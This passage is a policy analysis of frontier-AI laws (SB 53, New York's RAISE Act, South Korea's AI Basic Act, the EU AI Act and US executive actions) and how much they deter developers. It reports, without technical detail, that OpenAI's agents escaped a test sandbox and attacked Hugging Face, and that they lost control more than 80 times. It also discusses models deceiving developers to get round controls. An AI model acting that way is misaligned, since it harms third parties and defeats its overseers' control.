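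The company must also comply with the framework. If it does not, only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law's good-faith exception covers only false statements, so an honest mistake in complying is no defence.

Large developers have four other main duties:

- publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used internally;
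- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it.

SB 53 therefore penalizes companies for breaking their safety promises but lets them decide what to promise. For example, the Midas Project has complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. If the group is right, the release violated SB 53 and could cost OpenAI $1 million, whereas a year earlier it would have caused embarrassment at most. No fine under SB 53 has become public.

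Legislators weakened the bill when they amended it. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. A state department will instead recommend changes once a year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

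### Why a company may promise less

A company that risks a fine for breaking its framework has a reason to write a weaker one. SB 53 does little to stop this. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, but no official decides whether the approach is good enough. If a company weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

There is some evidence that companies respond this way. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which its critic Nathan Calvin considers weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, though it gave other reasons. But SB 53 cannot be the main cause of vague promises, because most companies' frameworks were already vague in 2025, before the law applied.

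Keeping a strict policy for the public and a mild one for the state is also legally risky. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. The law's ban on false statements covers anything a company says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that told the public it followed a strict policy, and knowingly did not, could face a fine even if it had followed the milder one.

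### The attack that California's law did not cover

California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Two of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death or injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

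The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not ask the models to escape. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had risen.

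SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, had a broader definition that included autonomous behaviour no user had requested, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would have given companies 72 hours to report such behaviour. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have chosen SB 1047.

The gap did little damage in this case because Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. But if Hugging Face had not noticed the breach, or had chosen not to disclose it, OpenAI could legally have decided not to report it to the state.

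In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by strengthening SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The change would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose confidential information. The request is good evidence that companies don't always want weaker rules. But the proposed definition is too narrow to cover agents' attacks on their own developer's systems, which California says have also happened at OpenAI.

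SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn might qualify. But the provision protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. Two of the three researchers say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety organisations.

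### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which lets the state act against dangers to the community. It does not cite SB 53.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without proper oversight and misleading the public about its safeguards. The state wants penalties and a court order to make the company stop. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. His complaint about who gets sued is fair, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI misled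 people.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53 had not produced this disclosure. Bonta's office had announced a subpoena around the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state was not satisfied with the response, which it says was mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, with no detailed account of all the incidents.

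SB 53 could still matter in this case. According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If any of those policies are part of its safety framework, this failure would violate SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state could probably use a breach of SB 53 to ask for a court order, a remedy SB 53 itself does not provide.

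Other states have acted too. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that want answers about the attack. Florida had already sued on 1 June over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration*. Personal liability could influence an executive more than a fine on the company.

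The private class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack has to rely on other laws, because only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. If the suit seeks damages, class members will normally have to show that the attack harmed them. That could be difficult because it was still unclear in July whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data. If they succeed, SB 53's $1 million limit will not apply, and the amount OpenAI owes will depend on the harm.

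### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act has no enforcement record because its duties start on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

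South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose models are trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that breaches these safety duties faces a fine only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised at least a year without fines, so the Act has had little chance to deter companies.

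### The European Union's duties and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duties and the largest fines. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce such a model's risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by attacking it. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it.

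A weak safety framework protects a company less in Europe than in California, because the EU AI Act itself requires companies to reduce risk. A company could follow an inadequate framework perfectly and still break that law.

The code of practice describes one way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories to the safety chapter give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model before release. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit that category far better than anything in SB 53. The reports go to officials, so the public may never learn what they contain.

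Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

The Commission promised to treat signatories that fell short of their commitments in the first year as acting in good faith, and it gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026. No fines are publicly known. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of whether the Commission will use its powers.

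### How much a fine deters

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, or about ten minutes of sales. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Equivalent in sales at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | 13 seconds |
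| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 10 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. Suppose a company can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of promised tests. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. The maximum EU fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 13%, since 13% of $1.5 billion is roughly $200 million.

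Both figures are simplified. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so most companies would pay less than the maximum. California's limit applies to each violation, and the law does not specify how to count them. If each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control were a separate violation, the limit would be $80 million, or 14 hours of sales.

The older consumer law could expose OpenAI to a larger penalty than the law on frontier AI, even though the California Attorney General's Office puts its maximum for an unfair business practice at only $2,500 per violation. In 1973 the state's Supreme Court counted violations of a related law on misleading advertising by the number of people who received the false statement. If a court did the same here and found that OpenAI had misled a million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though a judge would probably award far less.

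Supporters of SB 53 can reply that companies also fear the consequences of a fine. A court's finding that a company broke its own framework could help private plaintiffs, worry insurers and put off large customers. These risks make the law stronger than it looks in the table, but only if the attorney general brings cases.

### De facto licensing in Washington

The US federal government has no law written for frontier AI, but it has changed frontier developers' behavior faster than any of the laws above. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Bharath Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order's third section requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and set up a voluntary review of unreleased models. The order has no penalty for companies that decline the review, and it disclaims any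 licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In that article, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. He made the case again for Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

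The government disputes this. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Even if that is formally true, a company that has seen a rival lose its two best models has good reason to wait for permission. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives said it would be risky to skip the review.

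Losing a product for a few weeks can cost a company far more than a fine. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue earns a tenth of it from one model, and the government withdraws that model for 19 days, the same length of time that Anthropic's models were unavailable. The company would lose about $260 million in sales, or 260 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

This is strong evidence that the power to block a model changes behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it makes AI safer. The administration finished its review framework in early August but has not published it. Conner's open questions include which models it covers and who may see it. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that it applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American companies' open models, which nobody can recall after release.

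The review also focuses on releases, but some of the danger arises earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models the government had cleared in early July, took part in the attack on Hugging Face later that month. OpenAI had switched off the model's safety filters for an internal test. A decision about public release could not have prevented the attack, however careful the review.

People who otherwise disagree about AI have criticized the arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it, in practice, an involuntary approval system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* objects that it relies on broad presidential discretion. OpenAI complied but did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Conner proposes a law letting the government restrict a model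 temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Without such a law, Conner warns, a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

### Disclosure before and after the laws

The effect of binding rules is easiest to look for in the safety reports that companies publish with new models. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. Both companies would now risk a fine under SB 53. Google's explanation that its model was only a preview would be much less useful, because the law covers any model a company makes available to third parties. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, however, and a company might try to describe a preview that way.

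In 2026 critics complained more about thin reports than missing ones, as one would expect if the law made companies publish on time but did not make them include much detail. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, so it does not clearly forbid a thinner report like Anthropic's on Claude Fable 5. Criticism in 2025 may also have made companies more punctual.

The Future of Life Institute graded companies shortly before SB 53 took effect and again about six months later, which allows another rough comparison. Of the five American companies, only Meta improved and two got worse. Of the three Chinese companies, which California can hardly regulate, none improved and two got worse. The grades show no sign of a large improvement under the law, but eight companies are too few to rule out a modest one, and the grades cover much more than disclosure.

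Meta was also the only one of the five companies to refuse to sign Europe's code. Signing the code does not reliably indicate how much progress a company has made, and the same was true of the Seoul commitments.

SB 53 may matter more for what officials learn from it than for what it makes companies publish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a response to the dilemma between acting too early and too late, because it should give legislators more evidence for later laws. On this view, California should judge the law by the quality of the information it collects, and the law failed seriously by not requiring a report on the Hugging Face attack.

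### Delays, disclosure and pre-emption

Many of the duties in New York and Europe have yet to take full effect. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the first major amendment to the EU's Act came into force around the start of August 2026, just as the rules on high-risk uses were originally due. Europe has so far kept the starting dates for its duties on general-purpose models, which matter most at the frontier, although sceptics can reasonably suspect that governments will postpone anything expensive.

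California's SB 53 requires companies to comply with their safety frameworks, so it can require real tests and safeguards if the frameworks do. Published claims also give a state something to enforce. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, which it could not do if the company had never described them. Still, a company can satisfy SB 53 without meeting any particular level of safety, so the objection that such laws only make companies write documents is partly right.

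State laws could also disappear. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress could, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support is before Congress but has not passed.

Companies have a fair argument for a single national standard, since they would otherwise have to follow different definitions and deadlines in each state. SB 53 already partly solves this by letting California accept reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as its own.

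### Evidence due in 2027

California must publish annual summaries of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. If the first summary lists almost none, after a year in which OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times, the state will know that its definition of a critical safety incident excludes the events it most needs to know about.

To find out whether laws change conduct, researchers could compare how a company treats models just above and just below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The company's culture and competitors would be the same for both groups. For each model, they would record how many days outside evaluators had before release, what safeguards the company added and whether it delayed the launch. They would need the same records from before 2026, because companies already took more care with larger models.

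SB 53 has mostly produced paperwork if companies take more care with the covered models only in what they publish. If they also test those models for longer and sometimes delay them, the law is changing how companies develop and release models, which voluntary commitments have rarely done. Europe's larger fines would then further test whether binding rules change companies' behavior, if the Commission shows it is willing to impose one.
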